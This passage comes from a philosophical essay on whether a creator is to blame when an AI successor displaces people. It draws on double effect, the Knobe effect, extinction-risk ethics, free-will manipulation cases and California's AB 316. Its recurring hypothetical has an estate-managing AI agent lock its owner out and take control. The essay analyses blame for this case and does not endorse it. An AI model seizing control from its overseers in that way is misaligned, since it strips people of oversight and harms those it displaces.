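This objection is strong when someone makes a single choice, but creating a successor takes hundreds. A defender of the doctrine can reply that intentions guide what people do next. If an engineer offers the owner a free off switch in the second year, she will accept it if she merely foresaw losing control, but refuse it if she intended to. Similarly, a terror bomber would have a reason to go back if the civilians survived. Scanlon could answer that refusing the switch is another act, which the tenants can object to without knowing her motives. That seems right about the switch, but anyone deciding in the first year whether to leave her in charge of the project has good reason to ask what she is trying to do.

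The dispute matters less for blame, because even if Scanlon is right about permissibility, the tenants can fairly resent the attitude of the owner who hoped to silence them.

### How people judge side effects

Whether people call an outcome intentional seems to depend partly on whether they approve of it. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Other people, chosen at random, read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

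Most people who read about harm (82%) thought that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while most who read about help (77%) thought that he had not helped it intentionally. A second experiment, with 42 people, used a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill without caring what happens to the soldiers. When the order put them in the line of fire, 77% thought he had put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of danger, 70% thought he had not done so intentionally. Across both experiments, the average rating for blame in the harm stories was 4.8 out of 6, and the average for praise in the help stories was 1.4 out of 6. A creator who says he doesn't care about the people his successor will replace should therefore expect much more blame if they suffer than praise if they flourish.

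Later work has mostly confirmed the effect. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a replication database, lists two successful replications from 2018. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, used a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger difference, with 90.5% judging the harm intentional and 92.5% judging the help unintentional. But Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, tested sixteen stories on 416 Iranian students and did not find the effect. Only 26 students read each story, but a difference as large as the German one should show up even in groups that small. The effect may therefore depend on the story or on who reads it, and the German result comes from one story in one country.

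There is less agreement about what explains it. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues describe one camp that thinks the concept of intention is itself partly moral, and another that thinks people read further attitudes into the chairman. Some philosophers think people who answer this way are mistaken. Knobe notes that two of his critics, Adams and Steadman, accept that moral considerations shape how people use the word "intentionally".

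These experiments examine how people judge intention, so they can't show which acts are right. They still raise a problem for double effect, because if we call a harm intended when we already disapprove of it, we can't then use the intention to explain why the act was wrong. However, Knobe's chairman doesn't care about the harm at all, whereas the doctrine was mainly meant for people who care about the harm they foresee and regret it, as most creators would describe themselves.

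### When imposing a risk is itself a wrong

Most creators are not certain that their successors will displace anyone. Suppose one successor is sure to displace 50 people, while another has a 5% chance of displacing 1,000 and will otherwise displace nobody. The expected number of people displaced is the same, since 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. If only the expected number mattered, a creator would have no reason to prefer one successor to the other.

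Many moral theories give her a reason, but they don't all favour the same successor. Contractualists, who follow Scanlon in asking which rules nobody could reasonably reject, compare the complaints of individuals. Each of the fifty who are certain to lose their livelihoods has a strong complaint, while each of the thousand faces only a 5% chance of the same loss. This makes the gamble easier to justify, especially if all thousand stand to gain when it goes well. But contractualists disagree about whether to compare complaints before or after the outcome is known, and afterwards the gamble may leave a thousand people with complaints that are each as strong as those of the fifty.

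A theory that gives weight to repair is likely to favour the certain loss over the gamble. If fifty people in a town of a thousand lose their work, they have 950 neighbours who can help them. If everyone loses their work together, there may be no one nearby to help, and after extinction there would be no one left to repair anything. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm that exceeds what people could realistically repair. On that principle, the gamble could be wrong even though its expected toll is no higher.

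Imposing a risk can also wrong people when no harm follows. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he passed. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations made this look very unlikely. They still ended their report by calling further work highly desirable, but the test went ahead. We now know the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, so in one sense nobody was in danger from it. But those in charge didn't know that, and turning out to be right doesn't show that they had checked enough before the test.

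But imposing a risk on others can't always be wrong. Endörfer (2025) points out in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that we endanger others whenever we drive to work or use an electrical appliance. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, therefore defends a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm, but also takes into account the rights of the people who impose those risks. A creator's rights presumably allow her to run a business that poses ordinary dangers, but it is much harder to see how they could allow her to stake other people's whole future on its success.

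Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason for restraint, although the potential benefits of AI are far greater than five minutes saved. The company doesn't know the odds, it is risking the lives of everyone on Earth, and unlike the driver, it has asked hardly anyone.

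Even a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions, such as that it could be wrong to cross the street. He also discusses Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, or 160 million expected deaths at the present population, because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from them.

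This resembles a surgeon's defence of a dangerous operation. She deliberately imposes a risk of death on her patient, but only to reduce the risk he already faces. If advanced AI reduced everyone's overall risk, each of us would have a good reason to welcome it. But Aaronson would have to show that it reduces other risks by more than two percentage points, or brings some other benefit that makes up the difference, and that building it more slowly wouldn't do better. The comparison also leaves out consent, which a surgeon normally gets from her patient before operating.

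Häggström adds that a 2% limit means little if it applies to each new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. A creator must therefore count the risk of the whole project, just as the estate's owner should have added up her handovers.

Requiring consent from every affected person would block almost all large projects, but going ahead without it exposes some people to risks they never accepted. Häggström's alternative is collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks nothing like this has happened.

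### What developers say they foresee

In 2023 the heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei has since put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). TechSpot reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He considered the risk from current models low but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

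Others doubt that the odds can be estimated precisely. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that they are "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers every figure a wild guess and the danger far less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Some people use "doom" for outcomes short of extinction, according to the same article, so these estimates may refer to different outcomes. Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% certainly can't be compared directly.

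Even so, the people who made these statements are among the creators who knowingly take a risk. Some people want AI to replace humanity, but that is a different position. The numbers are rough, but that is a weak excuse. If Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the chance is still about 1%, the same as the taxi driver's.

### Whether a warning helps the person who gives it

*AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece in Capital Brief, finds it odd that AI company founders seem baffled when people believe their warnings. It is less clear whether those warnings count for or against the founders.

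Suppose a factory owner thinks his boiler may explode. It is better for him to warn the village than to keep quiet, because people can then move away or send for an inspector. If he keeps firing the boiler after that, he can't plead ignorance, but he would have known about the danger even if he had said nothing. His belief makes it worse to carry on, and the warning only reveals that belief. If we blamed creators more for giving a warning, we would give every worried creator a reason to keep quiet.

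How much a warning counts in favour of the person who gives it depends on what people can do with it. Villagers can leave a dangerous place, but nobody can move away from a danger to everyone, so the public can act on a developer's warning mainly through governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Altman, who had signed the extinction statement, later told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may have thought that other rules would work better. But someone who warns the public of extinction and opposes an obvious way to act on the warning should at least explain what people should do instead.

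A warning doesn't replace other precautions either. The Red Cross's rules of customary humanitarian law require armies to warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, but also to take all feasible precautions to spare them. By the same reasoning, a developer who expects a serious chance of catastrophe still has to reduce it, and to stop if he can't make it acceptable, unless his rivals' behaviour excuses him. A developer who doesn't believe his own warning is deceiving the public, though he isn't knowingly taking the risk he describes. Those who called Hubinger's post fear marketing suspected Anthropic of this.

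People can also answer a warning. If the owner of the estate tells her tenants in the first year that nobody may be able to overrule the agent, some of them will probably object. If she goes ahead anyway, she can no longer claim she thought they wouldn't mind.

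## Whether the successor's own choices relieve the creator

Unlike a boiler, a successor may decide to take over, so its creator can argue that someone else did it. The owner of the estate might tell her tenants that she only built the agent, and that the agent chose to shut her out. This defence helps her only if the agent can choose in the sense that matters for blame. Even then it is an odd defence, because she created the agent she is blaming.

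### When a second person's act breaks the chain

The classic statement of the defence is in *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They held that when a second person freely, deliberately and knowingly brings about a harm, the first person has not caused it. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken. The flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them. The stranger causes the fire that follows, although it wouldn't have happened without the cigarette.

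The principle doesn't apply if the second person's act isn't fully voluntary. A man who sends a small child to take a purse is the thief, and a reckless driver is responsible for the crash if someone swerves in panic to avoid him. The first person can also be responsible for a fully voluntary act if he had a duty to guard against it. In a 1948 English case, a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went to fetch wallpaper, and he had to pay for what a thief took. People who hire or persuade others to do harm are also responsible for it. Hart and Honoré thought that such people give someone a reason to do the act but don't strictly cause it.

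This list doesn't include making the second agent, presumably because in court cases the first person has almost never given the second his character. But making a successor resembles each of the exceptions. A successor that can't make free and informed choices is like the child. If the creator could foresee the takeover and others relied on her to prevent it, she is like the decorator, who was still careless even though the thief acted freely.

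A creator who gives her successor a strong wish to be in charge is somewhat like a person who hires a killer. But a person who is offered money can turn it down, while the creator helps decide what will tempt her successor. If she knows what the successor will do, she has more influence over the outcome than an employer has over a hired killer, but if she doesn't know, she has only made the harm possible.

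### Diana and Ernie

Philosophers have imagined a creator whose influence is perfect, mostly to argue about free will. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes Alfred Mele's version, the best-known design case, which is a thought experiment about an agent whom someone else made so that he would act in a certain way. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and she knows enough about both to work out what will happen. She therefore creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about.

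Diana doesn't have to interfere again. Mele specifies, in a passage quoted by Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, that Ernie will have ideal self-control, will think the matter over rationally and will act because he judges it best. Suppose that what he does is murder a man called Jones. Mele's zygote argument then runs as follows:

1. Ernie is not responsible for killing Jones, because of how Diana made him.
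2. As far as responsibility goes, there is no relevant difference between Ernie and anyone else who grows up in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything they do.

The first premise rests on many people's intuition that Ernie is only carrying out Diana's plan, however carefully he thinks it over. The second rests on how little Diana did. Ernie grows up and makes decisions like anybody else, and nobody tampers with him. If determinism is true, causes from before our birth also settle what the rest of us will do, and the only unusual thing about Ernie's case is that somebody planned it. Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even in a deterministic universe, have to reject one of the premises.

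Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion in smaller steps. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills White after some selfish reasoning that meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility:

- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning selfish enough that he decides to kill White.
- **Case 2:** The neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life, so that his reasoning is often selfish and leads him to kill White in these circumstances.
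- **Case 3:** Plum grew up in a selfish society that gave him the same tendencies.
- **Case 4:** Plum has the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, and nobody has manipulated him.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other. For instance, it can't matter whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the murder. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. Case 2 is the closest to building a successor because, as Gudmunsen points out, the neuroscientists are fallible like human designers, whereas Diana can predict everything Ernie does.

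### Hard-line and soft-line replies

Hard-line compatibilists accept that the manipulated person is responsible. Harry Frankfurt thought that responsibility depends on how a person's desires and choices fit together when he acts, regardless of who or what put them there. Michael McKenna takes Pereboom's cases in reverse, starting with Case 4, where an open-minded person should be unsure whether Plum is responsible. If neighbouring cases don't differ in this respect, she should be equally unsure about Case 1. McKenna also points to real people who change radically without having foreseen or controlled it, as some new parents and religious converts say they have. We usually still hold such people responsible.

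Philosophers who give a soft-line reply accept that the manipulated person is at least partly excused, but argue that he differs from the rest of us. Some of these replies concern people whose earlier character somebody has overridden. In another of Mele's cases, Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replace her values with a murderer's while she sleeps. The next day she kills her neighbour. She seems to have an excuse that Ernie lacks, because he had no earlier character to override. John Martin Fischer accordingly excuses Plum in Case 1 but not in Case 2, where the way he reasons has been his own from the start. If Fischer is right, it matters when the creator intervened. A successor may be responsible for acting on a wish to run the estate if it has always had that wish, but may not be if its owner rewrote its aims last night.

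Other soft-line replies focus on the manipulator. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) surveys several. Marcela Herdova suggests that Ernie is less responsible because he is Diana's tool. Robyn Repko Waller would blame him less because Diana intended him to do what he did and brought it about. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias ask whose decision is the "causal source" of the act, which they measure in two ways. The first is how reliably the outcome changes when the decision changes. An expert sharpshooter's choice of target is a better guide to where the bullet goes than a beginner's. The second is how well the connection holds up when circumstances change. A shot to the heart will kill in most circumstances, but a shot to the leg may not kill if a doctor is nearby. Deery and Nahmias think Diana's decision scores higher than Ernie's on both.

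The standard objection to these views is based on the case of Natalie, who is as kind as Sally until a strange electrical storm changes her in the same way. If Natalie is excused too, Sally's excuse can't depend on a manipulator. Deery and Nahmias accept that Natalie is responsible.

De Marco and Cyr describe another problem, which matters more for creators. If the psychologists blunder and Sally kills someone they had never heard of, she hardly seems more to blame than before, yet they didn't intend this death and had little control over it. Most displaced creators are in a similar position, because they didn't want to be displaced. So if a successor's excuse depends on its creator's intentions, the successor would mainly be excused when the creator planned to be displaced, and not when it took over against her will.

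### What Diana is responsible for

Philosophers have argued about Ernie far more than about Diana, but her responsibility is much easier to assess. Nobody forces her, and she knows exactly what will happen and intends it. She is surely as much to blame for Jones's death as if she had shot him. The only way to excuse her is to accept the conclusion of the zygote argument and add that her own choice was determined, but that would excuse everyone else too.

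If the hard-liners are right, Ernie kills Jones freely, deliberately and knowingly. Hart and Honoré's principle would then imply that Diana didn't cause the death, although she designed Ernie to kill Jones. So creating someone so that he will do harm has to count as another exception to the principle.

How far this exception extends is less clear. Suppose Diana wants Ernie for his music and has no interest in Jones, but knows for certain that Ernie will kill him. She no longer intends the death, but she is still willing to let Jones die to get the music. Now suppose she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that Ernie will kill anybody. Finally, suppose she has no more reason to expect a murder than most people have when they conceive a child. In this last case she seems blameless. Ernie's ability to choose is the same in every case, so it can't be what relieves her. The cases differ in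 how much she could foresee.

### Whether a designed machine can be to blame

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a machine could never be in Ernie's position, as hard-liners understand it, because designing a machine is too much like manipulating a person. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* quotes their claim that robots' "goals and values are necessarily manipulated". In their view, a robot can't get rid of the attitudes its engineers gave it, so it isn't fit to be held responsible, even if it has every other capacity a moral agent needs.

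*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) also treats design as a form of covert manipulation. People design companies too, but Courtenage thinks a company can be responsible because its choices depend on those of its human members, while a machine's choices do not. He allows an exception for machines whose design is so abstract that it leaves them enough freedom.

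The usual reply is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing, so if being shaped by outside forces excused machines, it would excuse people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters, and that people can be responsible in a deterministic universe as long as their choices come from goals that are authentically their own. Gudmunsen thinks this doesn't answer the objection, because Frankfurt and Fischer would say that a designed agent's goals can also be its own. Hakli and Mäkelä still need to explain what designers do to machines that nature and upbringing don't do to people.

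Gudmunsen, building on Deery and Nahmias, argues that an agent can't be responsible for an act if the causal source of that act is something another agent did. Ordinary people can mostly still be responsible on this view, because evolution, which isn't an agent, shaped many of their drives, and their parents' decision to conceive them is only weakly connected with what they go on to do. Designed machines mostly can't be, including those built with ordinary machine learning, unless the designer leaves the machine's character to something like chance or evolution. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* concludes that humans keep all the responsibility even when they evolve software, because programmers today decide how the candidates reproduce and which of them survive, and so still supply the rules indirectly.

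Gudmunsen later defended a more permissive view in *Designing responsible agents* (2025), arguing that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories make them much harder to design than others. On Frankfurt's view, a designer presumably only needs to give the machine the right kind of mind. On a view like Waller's, she would also have to avoid building it to carry out particular choices she has made.

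The later view is easier to accept. On the earlier one, two successors could have identical minds and do the same wrong for the same reasons, yet only the one that evolved could be to blame. It is also doubtful that a designer is always the source of what her machine does. Gudmunsen's thesis holds that we can trace every detail of a designed agent's behaviour back to its design. But we can trace a beginner's lucky bullseye back to her decision to shoot, even though that decision was a poor guide to where the bullet would go. A machine that learns from examples may do things its designer would never have predicted, so her decisions can be a poor guide to its behaviour too.

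Neither side of this dispute does much to relieve the creator of responsibility. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, she can't pass any blame to her successor, because it can't deserve any. If they are wrong, the successor may be to blame, but that doesn't show that she isn't. On the stricter of Gudmunsen's views, she could make a successor able to bear blame only by giving up much of her control over what it would want. She would then be responsible for choosing to give up that control.

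### Whether God is the author of sin

Theologians have long discussed a version of this problem, asking whether a God who made people and knew everything they would do is the author of their sins. Most Christian thinkers have said no. The Westminster Confession of 1646, for example, teaches that God ordains whatever happens but is not the author of sin.

Thomas Aquinas compared sinning to limping. A lame man's power of movement carries him forward, but he limps because his leg is crooked. In the same way, Aquinas thought, whatever is real in a sinful act comes from God, while the defect comes from the sinner. This defence of God would not excuse someone who had made the leg. If training made an agent want to keep power, its creator can't hold the agent alone responsible for that defect.

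Another traditional answer is that God permits sin but doesn't cause it, and permits it for the sake of some greater good, such as creatures who can love freely. A human creator could give a similar answer if she were aiming at a comparable good. But believers can assume that God knows the good is worth the harm, and she can't assume that she knows this.

Patrick Todd uses the old problem to make an argument about free will. De Marco and Cyr describe his example, in which God designs a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill Jones for selfish reasons. It would seem outrageous for God to blame Ernie afterwards, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy. Matt King replies that if this were the reason, nobody else could blame Ernie either, so it doesn't explain why it is especially wrong for God to blame him. God's own part in the murder looks like a better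 explanation, since we don't take an accomplice's reproaches very seriously. Jones's widow had no part in it, so she can still blame Ernie if he deserves it. In the same way, tenants could fairly resent a successor capable of deserving it, even if its owner's resentment sounded hollow.

In The Conversation's *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, the philosopher David Danks and the computer scientist Mike Kirby apply another medieval idea to AI. Medieval thinkers held that people use the intellect to work out what would be rational, and the will to choose among the options that remain. When it rains, we use the intellect to decide to take an umbrella and the will to choose the red one. If a person's intellect leaves her only one option, she isn't responsible, and one might conclude that God is, because God gave her that intellect. She is more responsible when her intellect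 leaves her more options.

Danks and Kirby suggest that developers provide an AI system's intellect, and that something like a will operates within the limits of that intellect. Suppose a self-driving taxi hits a pedestrian at a crossing. On their view, the developers are responsible if they wrote explicit rules for crossings. But if someone painted the crossing in an unusual way and the taxi did something its developers hadn't planned for, the taxi is responsible. Danks and Kirby disagree about what should follow from the taxi's responsibility.

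The first half of this is plausible, but the second isn't, because doing something unexpected is different from choosing it. Brakes can also fail in ways nobody planned for. Danks and Kirby themselves say that self-driving taxis almost certainly can't shape their own values, which most philosophers think a moral agent must be able to do. If so, the second accident may be nobody's fault, or the developers' fault for not testing the taxi on badly painted roads. The comparison also makes it easy to think that the developers must become less responsible as the taxi becomes more responsible.

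### Blame is not a fixed sum

Alex Kaiserman uses the term "pie fallacy" for the mistake of treating responsibility as a pie, so that a bigger slice for one person leaves less for everyone else. De Marco and Cyr mention a similar worry about cases where Diana designs Ernie, that people may notice Diana is to blame and wrongly infer that Ernie isn't. One way to avoid this mistake is to imagine that Diana is "stark raving mad" and so not responsible herself. Anyone who still wants to excuse Ernie must have a reason other than Diana's blame.

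Two people can both be fully to blame for the same outcome, so blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. Hannah Tierney and David Glick use a murder case against Deery and Nahmias. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on Thursday. The assassin's choices are more reliably connected with the details of the murder, but the boss's decision would still lead to the death under more changes in circumstances, because he could hire someone else if the first attempt failed. Neither man ranks higher on both measures, so neither seems to be the causal source, and Deery and Nahmias's theory may excuse both. Most of us would say that both are fully to blame.

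Compensation does have a fixed total. If the two men owe the widow £100,000, whatever one pays reduces what the other still owes. Courts spend much of their time dividing such sums, which may be why people are tempted to divide blame in the same way.

One person's conduct can still affect how much we should blame another. If the boss had threatened to kill the assassin's children, we would blame the assassin less because of the threat, not because blaming the boss leaves less blame for the assassin.

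Responsibility also depends on what we can expect of other people. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to an adult can normally assume that he won't stab anyone with it, but she would be reckless to hand the same knife to a toddler. The adult's ability to choose well is part of what makes it reasonable to trust him. A successor's ability to choose well could help relieve its creator of responsibility in the same way.

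### Four versions of the estate

Suppose the agent changes the passwords to the estate's accounts and locks its owner out. Suppose also that this wrongs the tenants and that nothing justified risking it. How much blame the owner and the agent each deserve depends on what the owner could foresee and on whether the agent is a moral agent.

| What the owner could foresee | The agent | Blame for the owner | Blame for the agent | A similar case |
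|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it was likely to shut her out | Not a moral agent | Full | None | Parking a lorry on a hill with the brake off |
| That it was likely to shut her out | A moral agent | Full | Full, unless its design excuses it | Hiring a known embezzler to keep the accounts |
| Very little | Not a moral agent | None, unless she should have found out more | None | A tyre bursts on a well-kept car |
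| Very little | A moral agent | None, unless she was careless in trusting it | Full, unless its design excuses it | A manager with excellent references steals |

Whether the agent is a moral agent greatly affects how much we should blame it, but has much less effect on how much we should blame its owner. If she knew that it was likely to shut her out, she is fully to blame either way. Soft-line and hard-line philosophers would disagree about the agent in the second row but agree about its owner.

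A successor's moral agency relieves its creator of more blame when she could foresee very little, because that agency affects how careful she had to be. An employer doesn't have to check everything a well-recommended manager does, and if the manager steals, we mostly blame him. A machine that can't understand right and wrong gives its creator no such reason for trust, so she has to test it and keep some way of stopping it. If it takes over even though nobody could have done better, there may be a true responsibility gap, although she may still have to help put things right.

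However, we trust managers partly because we have long experience of people like them, and because they could lose their careers or go to prison. A new kind of moral agent might have no track record and nothing to lose. Victor Frankenstein had a similar worry about the creature's companion, and trusted her less because she would be able to reason.

The owner may also have no idea whether her agent is a moral agent. In that case, she can't reasonably trust it as if it were one, and if she later claims that it was, we should remember that she has an interest in saying so.

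### The defence that California bars

California doesn't let defendants in civil cases rely on this claim. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule took effect on 1 January 2026.

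Under the rule, a plaintiff still needs some other ground for her claim, such as a lack of ordinary care, so creators aren't liable for everything their machines do. The California Civil Code also lets defendants present evidence about causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, they can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault.

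This fits the table fairly well, since a creator can still defend herself by showing how little she could foresee. But the section doesn't distinguish between AI systems that are moral agents and those that aren't. Its definition covers any engineered or machine-based system, whatever its level of autonomy, that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. The same rule would therefore apply to a successor that could deserve blame and to a faulty thermostat that uses machine learning.

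If the estate were in California and the tenants sued over an eviction, the owner couldn't defend herself by arguing that the agent had decided on the eviction alone, though she could call an engineer to testify that nobody could have predicted it.

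## What a creator owes the successor, and the comparison with parents

Suppose the agent that runs the estate is a moral patient, meaning that how its life goes matters for its own sake. The owner then has duties to it as well as to her forty tenants. She made it for her own convenience, decided what it would care about and couldn't have asked whether it wanted to exist. Parents are in a similar position, and philosophers disagree about why parents owe their children anything.

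### Why parents are responsible for their children

One explanation for parents' obligations is that they caused the child to exist. This explains why a couple whose contraception failed still have to look after the baby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation*, some causal theorists seem to think that parents owe the child compensation for putting it in a needy position. The owner of the estate clearly meets the causal condition, because the agent would not exist without her.

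Many other people qualify too. A child might not exist without the friend who introduced his parents, or the grandmother who kept asking for grandchildren. Philosophers call this the "too many parents" problem, and it is worse for an artificial agent, which might not exist without its investors, the designers of its chips and the people whose writing helped train it.

Causal theorists therefore look for a closer connection. Cholbi, in *How Procreation Generates Parental Rights and Obligations*, treats procreation as an action and not merely a causal relation. But fertility doctors act too, and Jason Hanna points out that they are often closer to the conception than a sperm donor is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation and Sale of Human Eggs and Sperm* (2017), the reply Hanna finds most promising is that someone who acts on another person's behalf doesn't acquire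 the resulting obligations if she has reasonable assurance that the other person will meet them. For example, an employee whose job produces pollution has no special duty to clean it up if her employer breaks a promise to do so.

The same reply would excuse most engineers at an AI company, as long as the company had given them some assurance about how it would treat what they made. Hanna argues in *Causal parenthood and the ethics of gamete donation* that the reply also weakens the causal theorists' complaint against sperm donors, who provide a service for the intended parents. *A lost cause?* finds fundamental problems in every causal theory, actual or possible.

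Voluntarists think that people become responsible for a child by taking on the role of parent. Elizabeth Brake holds that merely causing a child to exist creates a smaller obligation. She calls this "procreative costs", and it may amount to ensuring a minimum level of care. But suppose a couple conceive by accident, plan to give the baby up for adoption, and change their minds fifteen minutes after the birth. Voluntarism implies that for those fifteen minutes they were no more the baby's parents than anyone else, which is hard to believe.

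Millum argues that people take on the duties of parenthood through voluntary acts, and that social convention determines which acts count. There is no convention yet about what duties people take on when they switch on an agent, so on this view the owner may owe her agent very little until one develops.

Rivka Weinberg rejects both approaches. She compares eggs and sperm to hazardous materials such as explosives or pet lions. The owner of a pet lion is liable for the damage it does, whatever precautions he took. Likewise, people who risk conceiving a child "assume the costs (and rewards) of that risky activity", as Weinberg puts it in a passage quoted by Public Discourse.

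This "Hazmat Theory" seems to fit AI well, though the lion and the child involve different risks. The lion may harm the neighbours, whereas Weinberg worries mainly about what may happen to the child, who will have enormous needs and face all the risks of life. A successor can both cause harm and suffer it. On Weinberg's view, the owner of the estate would have to answer to her tenants for what the agent does and to the agent for what it goes through.

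### Where the three accounts disagree

Suppose a company trains a scheduling program and unexpectedly finds that it can suffer. A causal theorist would hold the company responsible for the program. Brake would probably say that the company owes it only basic care unless the company chooses to take on more. Weinberg's answer is less clear, because the company controlled the materials but did not know they were hazardous.

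Suppose a thief copies the estate agent and runs it in another country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a sperm bank mixes up its samples and a woman has a child with sperm that a man called Bruce had stored for his own use. Many people are inclined to say that Bruce has no parental responsibility. Voluntarists can easily agree, and so can Weinberg, since Bruce didn't choose this use of his sperm. Causal theorists have to explain why the mix-up breaks the connection. The estate's owner is in Bruce's position if she guarded her files well, but if she left them where anyone could take them, she is more like someone who forgot to lock the lion's cage.

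The accounts also differ about whether the owner can end her responsibility by selling the agent. A voluntarist can say that the buyer takes over the role. Weinberg thinks that nobody can fully transfer parental responsibility, because it includes a duty to love the child, which parents can't meet by sending strangers to their daughter's recital. In *The Risk of a Lifetime*, a review of Weinberg's book of the same name, Jensen replies that a child needs a parent's love but not any particular person's. His reply is even stronger for an agent that may not need love at all. But the owner would still have to choose the buyer carefully, just as parents who send their son to school must make sure he is learning.

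### Responsible for its existence or for its needs

The estate pays for the electricity, servers and maintenance the agent needs. Whether the agent has a claim to this money may depend on exactly what its owner is responsible for.

Philosophers have examined this question most closely in the debate about abortion. The University of Colorado's *Handout on the Responsibility Objection* (2020) quotes David Boonin's wording of a principle that many opponents of abortion rely on. If you voluntarily do something that foreseeably leaves someone needing your help to survive, and they wouldn't have needed it otherwise, they have a right to your help. A hunter who accidentally shoots a stranger must therefore get him to a hospital. By the same principle, the owner seems to owe the agent its electricity, since she built it knowing that it would stop without power.

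Harry Silverstein replied in 1987 that this reasoning confuses responsibility for someone's existence with responsibility for his needing help, given that he exists. The hunter is responsible for the stranger's need, because the stranger would be alive and well if the hunter had not acted.

One comparison is a doctor who gives a dying patient the only drug that can save him, knowing that it may ruin his kidneys years later. When it does, she is the only person whose kidneys could keep him alive. If she had done nothing, he wouldn't need her help, but only because he would be dead. She is responsible for his being alive, but not for his being ill rather than healthy, since she had no way to keep him alive and healthy. Many people would say that she doesn't owe him the use of her kidneys. She would owe him much more if she could have given him a harmless drug but chose the damaging one because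 it was cheaper.

If the owner is responsible only for the agent's existence, its needs give it no stronger claim on her than on a passer-by. If she is also responsible for its needs, she has to meet them. Human parents can't have a baby that needs no food, but an engineer can often choose what an agent will need, such as whether it will shut down without a monthly licence or long for company. This choice makes the engineer more like the doctor with two drugs.

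She might reply that a different design would have produced a different agent, so this one could not have existed without its needs. But that doesn't excuse her for adding needs later, for example with an update that makes a contented agent lonely.

Silverstein's distinction works less well for parents. No baby could exist without being helpless, so parents are responsible for their baby's existence but not, in his sense, for its needs. Yet nearly everyone thinks they must feed it. A voluntarist can explain this by saying that they took on the role. The doctor may also be a poor comparison. Her patient would have died without the drug and has reason to thank her, but the owner's agent didn't exist before she built it, so she didn't rescue it from anything. According to Jensen, Weinberg holds that existence isn't itself a benefit, only a condition for having benefits. If that is right, the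 owner can't count the agent's existence as a favour she has already done for it.

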